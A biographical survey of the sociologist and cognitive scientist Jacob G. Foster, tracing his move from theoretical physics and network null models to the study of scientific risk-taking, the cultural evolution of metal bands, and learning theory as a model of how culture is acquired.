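# Jacob G. Foster: career and research, from statistical physics to computational sociology

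## Who Foster is, and his training in physics (1999–2010)

Jacob G. Foster is a sociologist of science and cognitive scientist who trained as a physicist. He is Professor of Informatics and Cognitive Science at Indiana University Bloomington, where he moved after ten years in the sociology department at UCLA. He is also an External Professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a center in New Mexico for research on complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce behavior that the parts alone would not suggest. The institute's profile, *Jacob Foster*, gives his aim as understanding "what makes complex wholes more intelligent than their parts".

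Foster came to sociology late. According to *Jacob G. Foster*, his page at Indiana, he studied physics and mathematics until 2010, at Duke University, Oxford and the University of Calgary.

### Duke and Oxford

Foster entered Duke in 1999 on a merit scholarship and received a BS in physics in 2003. His fall 2023 CV also lists work in a quantum optics group and a Duke prize for literary theory. In his honors thesis, written under the theoretical physicist Berndt Müller, he asked whether the universe could have a second dimension of time, a question most physicists regard as closed.

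*Physics With Two Time Dimensions* (Foster and Müller, 2010), a preprint with the same title as the thesis, sets out the argument. Physicists are used to extra dimensions of space, which string theory requires, but they have strong reasons to reject extra dimensions of time. With two time dimensions, a traveler could steer around and arrive in the past, much as a walker can turn back on an open plane but not on a one-way track. The energy levels of the hydrogen atom would become complex numbers, so probabilities would no longer add up to one. Some disturbances of empty space would grow without limit, and some fields would have "ghost" states, whose norm (the quantity from which physicists calculate probabilities) is negative.

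All of this, Foster and Müller replied, assumes that the second time dimension is calm and nearly empty. Suppose instead that it is extremely hot, with a temperature T₅ far above any energy a laboratory can reach. Motion through it would then be a random jostling, and a time traveler aiming at a particular ancestor would almost certainly miss. The heat also repairs the calculation that gave complex energies. The potential between two static charges at distance r becomes

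V(r) = −(α/r) × [1 + 2(e^(−T₅r) + e^(−2T₅r) + e^(−3T₅r) + …)]

where α is the strength of the interaction. This is a real number, and when T₅ is large it hardly differs from the familiar −α/r. Foster and Müller added a bolder proposal. If the universe is classical at bottom and its motion in the second time dimension is chaotic, long averages over that motion reproduce the rules of quantum mechanics, with Planck's constant equal to T₅ times the smallest length in the theory.

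Foster and Müller could explain only in part why T₅ should be so high. It would also have to stay constant while the rest of the universe cooled, since otherwise the laws of nature would change over time. They conceded that causality in the usual sense would fail wherever the heat did not screen off the second dimension, for instance around the Big Bang. Foster's curriculum vitae still lists the paper as a preprint.

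In December 2002 Foster won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for graduate study at Oxford. The Duke Chronicle, in *Two seniors win Rhodes awards* (2002), reported that 981 applicants had competed for 32 places and that Foster planned to work with the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose on twistor theory, Penrose's reformulation of physics in which light rays are more basic than points of space and time. The project was to incorporate particles with mass into the theory. His subject had changed by the time he wrote up his Oxford research, which his curriculum vitae lists as "Conformal Invariance, Renormalization, and the Eternal Universe" (a theory is conformally invariant if changes of scale that preserve angles leave it unaltered). He also did research for Penrose's *The Road to Reality*, a survey of the laws of physics, and supervised its final editing.

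Foster left Oxford without a doctorate. His curriculum vitae lists him as a "DPhil Candidate" from 2003 to 2006 with a transfer thesis, which an Oxford research student submits to move from probation to full candidacy. In 2008, in the second year of a different doctorate, he wrote in *Jacob Foster*, his self-introduction for a Santa Fe Institute summer school, that he was "technically still" a candidate at Oxford.

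### Calgary: networks and null models

Foster did his doctorate in physics at Calgary, where he joined the Complexity Science Group in August 2006. His supervisors, Maya Paczuski and Peter Grassberger, worked in statistical physics, which derives the behavior of large collections from simple rules for their members. *Reinforced walks in two and three dimensions* (Foster, Grassberger and Paczuski, 2008) is a classic kind of statistical physics paper. It simulates a random walker that prefers places it has visited before. Earlier simulations had suggested that in two dimensions the walker wanders freely unless this preference exceeds a threshold, above which it collapses into a small region. With more extensive simulations, Foster and his supervisors concluded that the threshold is zero, so any preference makes the walker collapse.

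Most of his Calgary work, however, was about networks. A network is a set of nodes, such as web pages, proteins or people, joined by links (edges). A node's degree is its number of links. Physicists had taken up networks around 2000 and were finding many patterns in them, but it was hard to know whether a given pattern meant anything.

The usual answer is a null model, a randomized version of the data that keeps some features fixed and scrambles the rest. *Link and subgraph likelihoods in random undirected networks* (2007), by Foster, Foster and colleagues, discusses the most popular kind, which preserves each node's degree, the number of links it has. A computer picks two links at random, such as A–B and C–D, and swaps their ends to give A–D and C–B, unless one of those links already exists. After enough swaps, each node has as many links as before, but the links are otherwise random. Features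 that the real network shares with its scrambled versions are by-products of the degrees, so only the differences need explaining.

This matters for the physical Internet, whose hubs tend to link to minor nodes and less often to one another. Sergei Maslov and colleagues had shown that a significant part of this pattern comes from allowing only one link per pair of nodes, rather than from good engineering. If the Internet were wired at random, its two largest hubs would share several links. When only one is allowed, the surplus has to go to smaller nodes.

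Swapping takes computer time, and mathematicians have no exact formula for the result, so the 2007 paper gave an approximate one. In a large, sparse network with L links, the probability that two nodes of degrees k and k′ are linked by chance is about kk′/(2L + kk′). The approximation widely used at the time, kk′/2L, can exceed 1 for hubs. For example, in a hypothetical network of 10,000 links, it gives a probability of 2 for two nodes of degree 200, while the new formula gives 0.67.

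David V. Foster co-authored this paper and most of the network papers that followed. Jacob Foster's page on the Calgary group's site, *Jacob Foster*, identifies David as his brother. David earned his Calgary doctorate under the same two supervisors a year after Jacob, with the thesis Foster (2011), *Ensemble theory and the structure of complex networks*.

### Edge direction and the structure of networks

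The best-known result of the period concerns assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to nodes of similar degree. An assortative network, where hubs link to hubs, stays connected when nodes fail but is hard to immunize against an epidemic. Researchers measured assortativity with a single correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. In an influential classification, social networks had positive values, while biological and technological networks had negative ones.

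Many links, though, have a direction. A web page can link to another that does not link back. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Edge direction and the structure of networks*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010, that a node in such a network has both an in-degree (links arriving) and an out-degree (links leaving). There are therefore four correlations to measure: r(out,in), r(in,out), r(out,out) and r(in,in). In each label, the first word refers to the node where the link starts and the second to the node where it ends. A high r(in,out) on the Web, for example, means that pages with many incoming links tend to link to pages with many outgoing ones. Earlier studies had mostly ignored direction or measured only some of the four correlations.

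Each is an ordinary Pearson correlation, taken over all E edges:

r(α,β) = (1/E) × Σ (j − j̄)(k − k̄) / (σⱼσₖ)

α and β each stand for "in" or "out". For each edge, j is the α-degree of the node where it starts, and k is the β-degree of the node where it ends. The bars mark averages over the edges, and σⱼ and σₖ are the standard deviations of j and k.

Next comes the null model. Foster and his co-authors randomized each network by swapping edges so that every node kept both its in-degree and its out-degree, and they computed

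Z = (r in the real network − average r in the randomized networks) / (standard deviation of r in the randomized networks)

In an invented example, a network of company websites has r(in,out) = 0.20, while its randomized versions average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Z is then (0.20 − 0.05)/0.03 = 5, which is far too large to be due to chance. The raw correlation and Z can have opposite signs. In the food web of the Coachella desert, r(out,in) is −0.143, but the randomized webs average −0.229, so Z is +2.6. The web is less disassortative than expected from its degrees alone.

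Foster and colleagues applied the four measures to online and social networks, food webs, and word-adjacency networks, in which an edge runs from each word in a text to the next. The patterns differ between the main types of network, as one example of each shows.

| Measure | World Wide Web sample: r (Z) | Little Rock Lake food web: r (Z) | English text: r (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(out,in) | −0.062 (−145) | −0.301 (−5.9) | −0.226 (−69) |
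| r(in,out) | 0.257 (+344) | −0.221 (−7.5) | −0.203 (−33) |
| r(out,out) | −0.014 (−11) | 0.317 (+9.5) | −0.193 (−47) |
| r(in,in) | −0.023 (−3.3) | 0.142 (+4.2) | −0.238 (−50) |

In a sample of 325,729 Web pages, r(in,out) is 0.2567, compared with practically zero under random wiring. The real Web has 82.3 percent more links from "in-hubs" (the top 5 percent of pages by in-degree) to "out-hubs" (the top 5 percent by out-degree) than the randomized versions have. More than half of the in-hubs are also out-hubs, and the pages that are both link heavily to one another. Foster and his co-authors suggested that this helps people find their way, since a trusted page leads to pages full of useful links.

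A standard model of how the Web grows does not produce this. In the model, new pages link to pages that are already popular, and further links appear between existing pages by a similar rule. Foster and his co-authors ran it three times at the size of the real sample and got values of r(in,out) between −0.032 and −0.020. The model was built to match the Web's degree distribution and does so well enough, but it makes too few links between double hubs.

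In a food web, an edge runs from the eaten to the eater, so in-degree counts a species' prey and out-degree its predators. All five food webs had negative r(in,out), meaning that species with many kinds of prey are eaten mostly by species with few predators, as expected if life is arranged in levels from plants to top carnivores. Two simple models reproduced the common pattern. In the cascade model, each species gets a random position on a line and eats species below it with a fixed probability. In the niche model, each species eats everything within some range, including its own kind. The cascade model gave the pattern more reliably, but neither model typically gave the positive Z in r(out,in) found in the Coachella web.

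Neither of the two candidate explanations accounted for the word networks. The first was that a few grammatical words ("the", "of") alternate with many content words. A model built on that idea gave correlations near −0.97, while those of the four real languages lay between −0.19 and −0.28. The second was that word frequency alone explains the correlations. To test this, Foster and his co-authors scrambled the order of the words in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The raw correlations (r) came out about right, but Z was around +44 on every measure, whereas the real text had negative values throughout. A model can match the data on r but not on Z, or the reverse, which is a good argument for reporting both.

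The Z-scores need careful interpretation, however, because they grow with the size of the network. Wikipedia's r(in,out) is only 0.017, but with 1.6 million pages its Z is 125, so the evidence for the tendency is overwhelming even though the tendency is very weak. Foster and his co-authors rescaled the Z-scores to compare networks of different sizes, but the rescaled profile shows only which of the four measures stands out within a network, not how strong the effect is. The classes are also not entirely clear-cut, since r(in,out) did not differ significantly from chance in a network of political blogs. The paper's negative result about growth models seems firmer, because it rests on the sign and size of r as well as on Z.

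### When the null model misleads

Researchers randomizing a network may want to preserve its triangles as well as its degrees. Real networks are full of triangles (two friends of one person are often friends with each other), and plain swapping leaves far too few. The obvious fix is to favor swaps that create triangles. David Foster, Jacob Foster and colleagues (2009) tried this in *Clustering Phase Transitions and Hysteresis* and found a hidden problem with it.

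They gave each possible network an "energy" H = −βn, where n is its number of triangles and β sets the strength of the reward for triangles. As in physics, low energy means high probability. The computer accepts every swap that keeps or raises n, and accepts a swap that destroys triangles only with probability e^(−β × triangles lost). As β increased, in every network whose nodes differed in degree, n rose gently at first and then, unexpectedly, jumped several times, each time because a group of hubs had formed a dense core. Triangles reinforce one another because a swap that removes a link shared by many of them would destroy them all, so the computer almost never accepts it.

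For the same reason, the process did not reverse when the brothers and their supervisors lowered β again, and the cores survived far below the value at which they had formed. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis, as in a magnet that stays magnetized after the current is turned off. The hysteresis persisted even after more than 25 million attempted swaps at each value of β.

An existing null model is tuned toward the real network's number of triangles instead of favoring ever more triangles. This hides the jumps, but the problem remains. When the model started from a real network of yeast proteins, and again from one of collaborating physicists, the strongest clusters were still largely in place after more than a billion attempted swaps. Anyone who used these "random" networks as a baseline would be comparing the original with a near copy, and would wrongly conclude that its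 clusters were nothing special. Scrambling the network completely before each new sample helps, but it takes much more computing.

### Toward sociology

The brothers used that remedy in *Clustering Drives Assortativity and Community Structure in Ensembles of Networks* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2010), which proposed that triangles alone could explain the assortativity of social networks. Sociologists had long emphasized homophily, the preference of like for like, so it had seemed natural to explain assortativity by popular people seeking each other out. The brothers and their colleagues took the degrees of three real networks and one random one, increased the number of triangles, and found that assortativity rose sharply. Increasing assortativity had much less effect on the number of triangles. This is because nodes can share many triangles only if their neighbors have similar degrees,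 whereas nodes of similar degree can link to each other without closing any triangle.

Two maps of protein interactions in yeast support the idea. One comes from an experiment that pulls out whole complexes and links every pair of proteins within each. It is rich in triangles and assortative, like a social network, though nobody attributes this to a preference among well-connected proteins for each other. The other map comes from testing proteins two at a time, and it has neither property. The simulations show that closing triangles is enough to produce assortativity, but not whether it is the cause in any actual society. The asymmetry also weakened when a few nodes had very high degrees, and Foster and his co-authors acknowledged that they had not ruled out another explanation, that people belong to communities and this produces both the triangles and the assortativity.

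By this time Foster's plans went beyond network methods. His Calgary page, whose latest entry is a talk of April 2009, lists a project on sociological theory with the sociologist Arthur Frank and another on the economies of online games with many players. He hoped the games would lead to a "high-throughput social science", with virtual worlds supplying data on the scale that physicists are used to. The page gives the title of his doctoral thesis as "Network Analysis and Virtual Worlds: Steps to a High-throughput Social Science", but the thesis in the university library is Foster (2010), *On the methodology of complex network analysis*. His 2023 curriculum vitae lists no published paper on virtual worlds.

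The plan for sociological theory was the more ambitious of the two. Foster wrote that attempts to bring chaos theory or complex systems into sociology had achieved little because they either ignored sociology's own theorists or drew too superficially on the science. He saw better material in writers such as Norbert Elias, who had described society as a changing web of dependence between people decades before physicists discovered networks. For the 2008 summer school, Foster asked what it means "to take the social sciences seriously", as fields with their own histories and theories rather than just a supply of data for physicists' tools. The plan had not yet produced results. The edge-direction paper already listed his next affiliation, the sociology department of the University of Chicago, where he had taken a postdoctoral position under James Evans.

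## Chicago and the study of how scientists choose problems (2010–2015)

The postdoctoral position lasted from 2010 to 2012. Foster stayed on as a research associate in 2013, then moved to UCLA later that year. Evans is a sociologist who studies science through its texts, and the two have kept writing together, in later years about AI. Foster had worked out at Calgary how to tell whether a pattern in a network is meaningful. He now studied the network of scientific knowledge, whose growth and patterns come from scientists' decisions about what to work on.

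### Metaknowledge

Evans and Foster set out their program in "Metaknowledge", a 2011 review in *Science*. Metaknowledge is knowledge about knowledge. A paper on a drug makes a claim about that drug, but computer analysis of a million such papers can also show which drugs researchers like to study, which methods they trust, who works with whom, and how all of this affects what they claim. Large electronic archives had only recently made such analysis possible.

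Evans and Foster wanted to use the results to guide research by pointing out accepted findings that needed another look and connections nobody had tried. For example, if twenty papers support a claim but most come from one group of collaborators using one method, the claim has weaker support than twenty independent papers would give it.

The program soon received funding through the Metaknowledge Research Network, which the John Templeton Foundation supported with $5.2 million from 2013 to 2016. Foster's curriculum vitae lists him as a co-principal investigator of the network.

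### Five ways to add to what science knows

The main result of Foster's Chicago years is a study of how scientists choose problems, the preprint *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013). It starts from the "essential tension" in research that the historian Thomas Kuhn described in 1959. Working within a tradition reliably produces papers, but high standing goes to those who do something original, and original projects often fail. Historians and sociologists had documented this tension in qualitative studies. Foster and Evans, with Andrey Rzhetsky, a professor of medicine and human genetics, wanted to measure it across a whole area of science.

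They chose biomedical chemistry because the US National Library of Medicine labels each article in its MEDLINE database with the chemicals it covers. The preprint uses 6,455,756 abstracts from 1934 to 2008, each with at least two chemical labels. Each chemical is a node in a network, and two chemicals are linked if they appear in the labels of the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 84.7 million links. The library introduced the labels in 1980, so the analysis concentrates on 1983 onward.

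The network falls into clusters of closely related chemicals, which correspond roughly to subfields. To find them, Foster and colleagues used an algorithm that Martin Rosvall and the biologist Carl Bergstrom had developed. It imagines a walker who moves at random from chemical to chemical, and draws boundaries around the regions where the walker tends to linger. Every link in a new article is then an instance of one of five strategies:

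- A jump brings in a chemical that was not in the network before.
- A new consolidation links two known chemicals in the same cluster for the first time.
- A new bridge links two known chemicals in different clusters for the first time.
- A repeat consolidation returns to a known link within a cluster.
- A repeat bridge returns to a known link between clusters.

A 2007 article, for instance, showed that a small protein fragment protects nerve cells against kainic acid, a neurotoxin. This was a new consolidation because both substances were already in the network, in the same neurobiological cluster, but no earlier article had linked them.

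In the preprint, 85.8 percent of all links from 1983 to 2008 are repeats, 12.4 percent are new consolidations and bridges, and 1.8 percent are jumps. The proportion of repeats seems to be similar in the version that the *American Sociological Review* published in 2015, since UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) also gives a ratio of six to one. UCLA's *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015) reports that just over 60 percent of papers made no new connection. This figure is lower because it counts papers instead of links. An article with ten chemicals contributes 45 links, so it can contain a new link and still consist mostly of repeats.

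Counting links this way can connect two chemicals that appear in the same article but have little to do with each other, because one may be the subject of the experiment and the other a routine ingredient. Foster and colleagues acknowledged that some of their links are false for this reason. These false links could inflate the count of innovations when two substances are paired by chance, or the count of repeats when standard ingredients appear together in thousands of articles.

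### Is scientists' attention narrowing?

The shares of the five strategies hardly changed over the 25 years. This surprised Foster and his co-authors because the opportunities had grown so much, from 22 untried pairs of known chemicals for every known link in 1983 to 188 in 2008.

To interpret this they used a simple model, adapted from one that Rzhetsky had published with other colleagues in 2005. Like a null model, it has random choice as its baseline. A single imaginary scientist, who stands for the whole community, chooses between a jump, a new link and a repeat. The probability of a new link is

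P(new) = νN / (νN + ρR + J)

N is the number of untried pairs, R is the number of past appearances of known links (a link that has appeared 3,000 times counts 3,000 times), and J is the number of possible jumps. The weights ν and ρ express how attractive a new link and a repeat are, respectively, compared with a jump. N grew so much that new links would have taken over the literature if the weights had stayed the same. New links did not take over, so the model fits the data only if the preference for repeats over new links, ρ/ν, increased over time, and it did rise sharply. Foster and colleagues concluded that biomedical scientists were increasingly concentrating on what they already knew.

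The model's predictions correlate with the observed shares at 0.983, but this is not a demanding test, because the weights for each year come from the previous six years and the shares barely change from year to year.

A bigger problem is that most untried pairs of chemicals are not worth trying. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, whether or not the new pairs are worth trying. Foster and colleagues replied that scientists were still missing opportunities even if the overwhelming majority of pairs were hopeless. That is plausible, given how many pairs there are, but it supports the claim that scientists are conservative better than the claim that they are becoming more so. The second claim also requires that the share of worthwhile pairs has not been shrinking.

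### The risk calculation

Although original research strategies are rare, Foster and colleagues found that articles using them receive more citations in the three years after publication. A strategy that is ten times less likely brings 2.26 more citations on average. The results of rare strategies also vary more.

These figures cover only work that reached publication. A project that fails completely earns nothing and leaves no trace in MEDLINE, so nobody can read the failure rate from the data. Foster and his co-authors instead calculated how low it would have to be. For this they sorted whole articles into three types: a repeat project has no new links or chemicals, a new project has at least one new link but no new chemical, and a jump project has at least one new chemical. The expected reward of a project is

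expected citations = probability of success × mean citations if it succeeds

A scientist who cares only about average citations should have no preference between a repeat and a new project when the chance of publication times the average citations per publication is the same for both. Published repeats averaged 8.38 citations and published new projects 11.00, so a new project has to be published at least 8.38/11.00 = 0.76 times as often as a repeat to do as well. The last column of the table applies this ratio to a hypothetical case in which 80 of every 100 repeat projects lead to a publication.

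| Type of project | Mean citations, 1983–2002 | Success rate needed, relative to a repeat | Publications needed per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 1 | 80 |
| New | 11.00 | 0.76 | 61 |
| Jump | 12.90 | 0.65 | 52 |

Foster and colleagues doubted that new projects succeed this often, and concluded that a scientist who wants citations should stick to repeats. The abstract of the published version, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), has the same conclusion, that the extra reward does not make up for the risk of failing to publish.

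The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on a judgment about failure rates that the authors could not check. A chemist who fails to find a new link can often still publish something about the known ones, so a failed attempt loses less than the formula assumes. But original projects probably take longer, which the formula ignores. The formula also assumes that citation averages depend only on strategy, when well-known laboratories may both innovate more and attract more citations whatever they do.

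### Playing for posterity

Foster and colleagues argued that scientists publish more original papers than they would if they wanted only citations, and suspected that some are after a bigger reward. Foster said in UCLA's press release that scientists who innovate "are playing for posterity". The team identified 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and examined 241,176 articles that the winners had published in the 30 years before their awards. Jumps and new consolidations appear more often in these articles than in the literature as a whole. The winners of the twelve most prestigious general awards, including the Nobel Prizes, show the same pattern. The differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to how rare these strategies are.

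However, the comparison groups scientists by whether they won prizes, so a chemist who took risks for 30 years and won nothing is counted with those who never took any. The same pattern would appear if prizewinners took no more risks than other scientists but chose them better or had better luck, and the preprint leaves this question open. The comparison therefore shows that great recognition and original work go together, but not that scientists take risks because they hope for recognition.

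The published article won a paper award from a section of the American Sociological Association in 2016. It also frames the argument with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of science as a field in which researchers compete for recognition. It makes the same practical proposals as the preprint. Universities could make job security depend less on steady output, as Bell Labs did in the mid-20th century, when its scientists could work for years before anyone evaluated a project. Funders could support people instead of projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, or make it less risky to propose an odd idea.

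### What the habit costs science

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) argued that caution in choosing problems is good for science as a whole only at first. Their paper, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with Evans and the computer scientist Ian Foster as the other authors.

Knowledge is again represented as a network of chemicals, and an experiment as an attempt to uncover one of its links. Rzhetsky and colleagues took two considerations, importance and difficulty, from earlier qualitative research on how scientists choose problems, and defined each in terms of the network. A chemical's importance is its degree, or number of links, since much-studied chemicals have many. A problem's difficulty is the distance in the network between the two chemicals it would connect, so linking two chemicals that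 share a neighbor is easier than linking two from remote parts of the network.

They then inferred from millions of papers and patents, published over 30 years, that scientists typically prefer to stay near important molecules and that this preference grew stronger over time.

To find out whether other strategies would do better, they used a supercomputer at Chicago to test thousands of them on a sample of the network and compared how many experiments each needed to uncover it. The typical strategy works well in a young field, where an experiment close to an important molecule has a good chance of revealing something new. As the field matures, most of the nearby links are already known, so further experiments there add little. The more efficient strategies involve more risk and connections over longer distances as the field matures, whereas real scientists move in the opposite direction.

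A scientist who needs to publish every year has good reason not to do this. The safest experiment is still the one next to a famous molecule, even if another laboratory would soon have done it anyway. The duplication does that scientist very little harm, but science as a whole has to fund both experiments. Unpublished failures lead to more duplication. If 20 laboratories each plan to test a plausible link that does not exist, and the first publishes its failure, the other 19 can do something else. In the simulations, publishing failures sped up discovery substantially.

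The simulated scientists searched a network that real scientists had already mapped. The network omits real links that nobody had tested, so the regions scientists neglected may look emptier than they are. If anything, this put the adventurous strategies at a disadvantage, yet they still performed better. The simulations are less helpful for deciding how much risk a funder should take, because a strategy that uncovers the network quickly may not find the links that matter most to patients.

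In the preprint *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), Carl Bergstrom, Foster and the economist Yangbo Song modeled a race in which the first scientist to solve a problem gets all the credit, V. A scientist with "scientific capital" h (ability, staff, equipment) who joins the race can expect to gain (V − xd) × h/H − F, where H is the combined capital of everyone in the race, d is the difficulty of the problem, x is the value of the ordinary work that each unit of capital would otherwise produce per unit of time, and F is the cost of getting started. F is the same for everyone, so only those with the most capital should enter. In one example, three linguists with capital of 10, 5 and 4 consider deciphering a prehistoric inscription, with V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4. The first two can expect to gain 6 and 1, while the third would lose 0.84 by joining them. The paper also shows that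 sharing partial results can delay a full solution. In another example, two scientists work on a problem with two stages, the second of which is not worth the weaker scientist's effort on its own. If they publish the first stage separately, the weaker scientist leaves after it. If only the full solution counts, both stay to the end. The expected time to a full solution is 2.44 units with sharing and 2.31 without. The difference is small and the example was built to produce it, so it shows that openness doesn't always speed up science, but not that it often slows it down.

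### Later tests

Studies of other data have found similar conservatism. In *The clinical trials puzzle*, Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023) examined 356,403 clinical trials from four decades. Over 96 percent tested drugs that act on proteins targeted in earlier trials. At the current rate, it would take 170 years to reach every protein that a drug could act on. Vasan and colleagues traced this to two habits: returning to popular proteins and moving on only to proteins that interact with them. These habits closely resemble the strategy that Rzhetsky and colleagues had inferred from papers and patents. Trials are expensive and patients bear the risks, so some of this caution may be sensible.

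*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists connect only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and that this percentage, like the five strategies, has changed little. Its explanation is less critical of scientists. The number of possible combinations of facts grows, but the literature grows at roughly the same pace, and many of the missing combinations may be ones that did not work.

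Simulations give some support for exploring widely. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, simulated scientists run experiments, build theories and learn from one another, and those who choose their experiments at random end up with the most accurate theories. In *Exploitation vs. Exploration in Research Labs*, Zhuo (2025) uses detailed public data on how organizations allocate their resources to estimate how decision-makers choose. Such data could help with the main gap in the risk calculation, because they cover what people decided to try as well as what they published.

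A recent finding complicates the advice to take risks. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents were from their authors' earlier work. The farther researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact the new work has, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades. Work that moves far is also less likely to be published.

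This and the finding that original papers earn more citations can both be right, because the two studies measure different things. A link can be new to chemistry even though its discoverer has studied both chemicals for years, and a chemist who changes fields may start by repeating what everyone there already knows. If both findings are right, the originality that earns citations comes mainly from people who know the area well, which is consistent with the prizewinners' preference for new links within a cluster. Rzhetsky's advice in 2015 was to "be adventurous and explore as broadly as possible". That may be poor advice for most scientists, even if it helps a field as a whole, which can spread its people out.

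## UCLA and the study of how culture changes and is learned (2013–2023)

Foster joined UCLA's sociology department as an assistant professor in 2013. He became an associate professor in 2020 and a full professor in 2023. He spent the 2020–2021 academic year on sabbatical in the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in Princeton.

At UCLA he taught social networks, sociological theory and a course called Machine Learning for Social Scientists. Machine-learning programs find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Sociologists can use them just to sort large amounts of text, but Foster thought they could also contribute to theory, since a program that learns from examples might serve as a model of a person learning a culture. His 2023 curriculum vitae lists a seminar at the Institute for Advanced Study titled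 "Computation, Evolution, Construction: Three Tools for Re-imagining the Social". Most of his UCLA work on culture uses evolution or computation to explain how ideas come and go in a population or how a person acquires them.

### Inventions have many parents

In 2013, his last year at Chicago, Foster co-taught a course called "Do Ideas Evolve?". A simple argument that they do is that ideas vary, people copy some more than others, and the copies keep features of the originals. Cultural evolution, the field built on this comparison with biological evolution, borrows its models from biology, but some of them need reworking because ideas do not reproduce the way animals do.

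The 2019 book chapter "Promiscuous inventions", by Foster and Evans, is about how to model cultural evolution when an invention can have any number of parents, of any kind. The first cars, for example, took wheels and chains from bicycles, bodies from carriages and engines from workshop machinery. Biologists can draw the history of animal species as a branching tree because an animal has one or two parents, nearly always of its own species. The history of inventions is a network, because lines of descent that separated long ago can rejoin. Foster and Evans's earlier work on chemistry rested on a similar premise, since it counted a discovery as a new link between known things.

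Foster also studied where new ideas come from. Accurate copying cannot add new practices, and existing ones can die out, so a population that only copied would grow less varied over time. "Not by transmission alone" (2021), which Foster wrote with Susan Perry and five other colleagues, is about the role of invention. Foster's 2019 curriculum vitae lists it under the working title "Culture evolves by both copying and innovation", which summarizes its thesis. Biologists can often treat mutation as random noise, but an inventor may be looking for something and may know a good deal about where to look, so invention needs its own explanation. The spread of inventions also needs explaining, because an invention that dies with its inventor leaves no tradition. Perry, Foster and three of the same colleagues addressed this in a 2022 review, "What makes inventions become traditions?".

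### The births and deaths of metal bands

Foster's main empirical study of cultural evolution is about heavy metal. He wrote *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Cultural Change* with the evolutionary biologist Daniele Silvestro and Bernard Koch, then his doctoral student and now an assistant professor at the University of Chicago. They treated metal bands as a population and studied how fast new ones appeared and old ones disappeared, much as a paleontologist would study species. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Modeling the Dynamics of Cultural Diversification*, an online course that grew out of this work, recommends the approach for changes too large or slow to trace to individual people, and for cases where records of individuals are incomplete.

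The data cover all metal bands active between 1968 and 2000. From the dates when bands start and stop, one can calculate two rates:

birth rate λ = new bands / band-years

death rate μ = bands that end / band-years

A band-year is one band active for one year. The net diversification rate is λ − μ. Suppose a scene averages 200 bands over a year in which 60 form and 20 break up. Then λ is 60/200, or 0.30, μ is 20/200, or 0.10, and the scene is growing by about a fifth a year. The raw count of new bands would be a poor guide because its meaning depends on the scene's size. In a scene of 2,000 bands, 60 new ones would give a λ of only 0.03.

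Both rates fluctuate by chance, especially when there are few bands, so a real change can be hard to tell from luck. Koch and his colleagues used LiteRate, a program that draws on methods Silvestro and others had developed for fossils. It samples a large number of possible histories, each with its own rates and dates when they change, and samples a history more often the better it accounts for the observed births and deaths. If most of the sampled histories contain a jump in the birth rate around the same year, the jump is probably real. The task is harder with fossils, because a species may have existed long before its oldest known fossil and long after its youngest. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Interpreting LiteRate* reports that the shifts in the rates divide metal's history into several stages.

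The method suits inventions that draw on many earlier ones, because it requires dates but no family tree. As in biology, births are expressed per existing band, as if each new band descended from a single old one. For metal, this is only a convenient way to scale the numbers.

To explain the rates, the team fitted a model of competition. Biologists expect new species to arise less often, and existing ones to die out more often, as an environment fills up. In the simplest version, with N species or bands alive,

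λ = λ₀ − aN and μ = μ₀ + bN

where λ₀ and μ₀ are the rates in an empty environment, and a and b measure the effect of crowding. Growth stops when λ equals μ, at N = (λ₀ − μ₀)/(a + b). With invented values of 0.5 and 0.1 for the starting rates, and 0.0003 and 0.0001 for a and b, the scene levels off at 1,000 bands.

Koch, Silvestro and Foster found strong evidence that competition had shaped metal music throughout its history. In their account, ideas compete for people's limited cognitive resources, meaning the effort that fans and musicians can put into learning about the music and reproducing it. This is plausible, but birth and death rates alone cannot be used to identify what is scarce, because a scene limited by record contracts or places to play would also slow down as it filled.

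In an earlier study, *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied a similar model to the car and truck models produced between 1896 and 2014, and could test competition against some alternatives. Silvestro was a co-author, and the lead author, Erik Gjesfjeld, later became a postdoc with Foster. Competition had more to do with the changing number of car models than oil prices or gross domestic product did. The rates at which models appeared and disappeared both fell fourfold, and over the last thirty years more models disappeared than appeared. Crowding therefore seems to matter in two very different industries, though limits on what fans have time to learn can hardly explain its effect on cars.

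The metal study is available as a preprint. By fall 2023 the *American Journal of Sociology* had asked for a revised version.

### Culture as a learning problem

A population of bands can persist only if people keep learning how to play and enjoy the music. Foster proposed a way to think about that side of culture in "Culture and computation: Steps to a Probably Approximately Correct theory of culture", a 2018 article in the journal *Poetics*. The title refers to a theory of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees examples and has to work out the rule behind them. No finite set of examples can guarantee success, so the theory asks for less: the learner should probably (with probability at least 1 − δ) end up with a rule that is approximately correct (wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases). If the true rule is one of H possible rules, a learner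 who picks any rule that fits all the examples needs at most

m = (1/ε) × [ln H + ln(1/δ)]

of them. Imagine a newcomer trying to work out when people in a town shake hands. With 1,000 possible rules, 100 observed greetings are enough to be 95 percent sure of a rule that fails at most one time in ten. With a million possible rules, 169 are enough.

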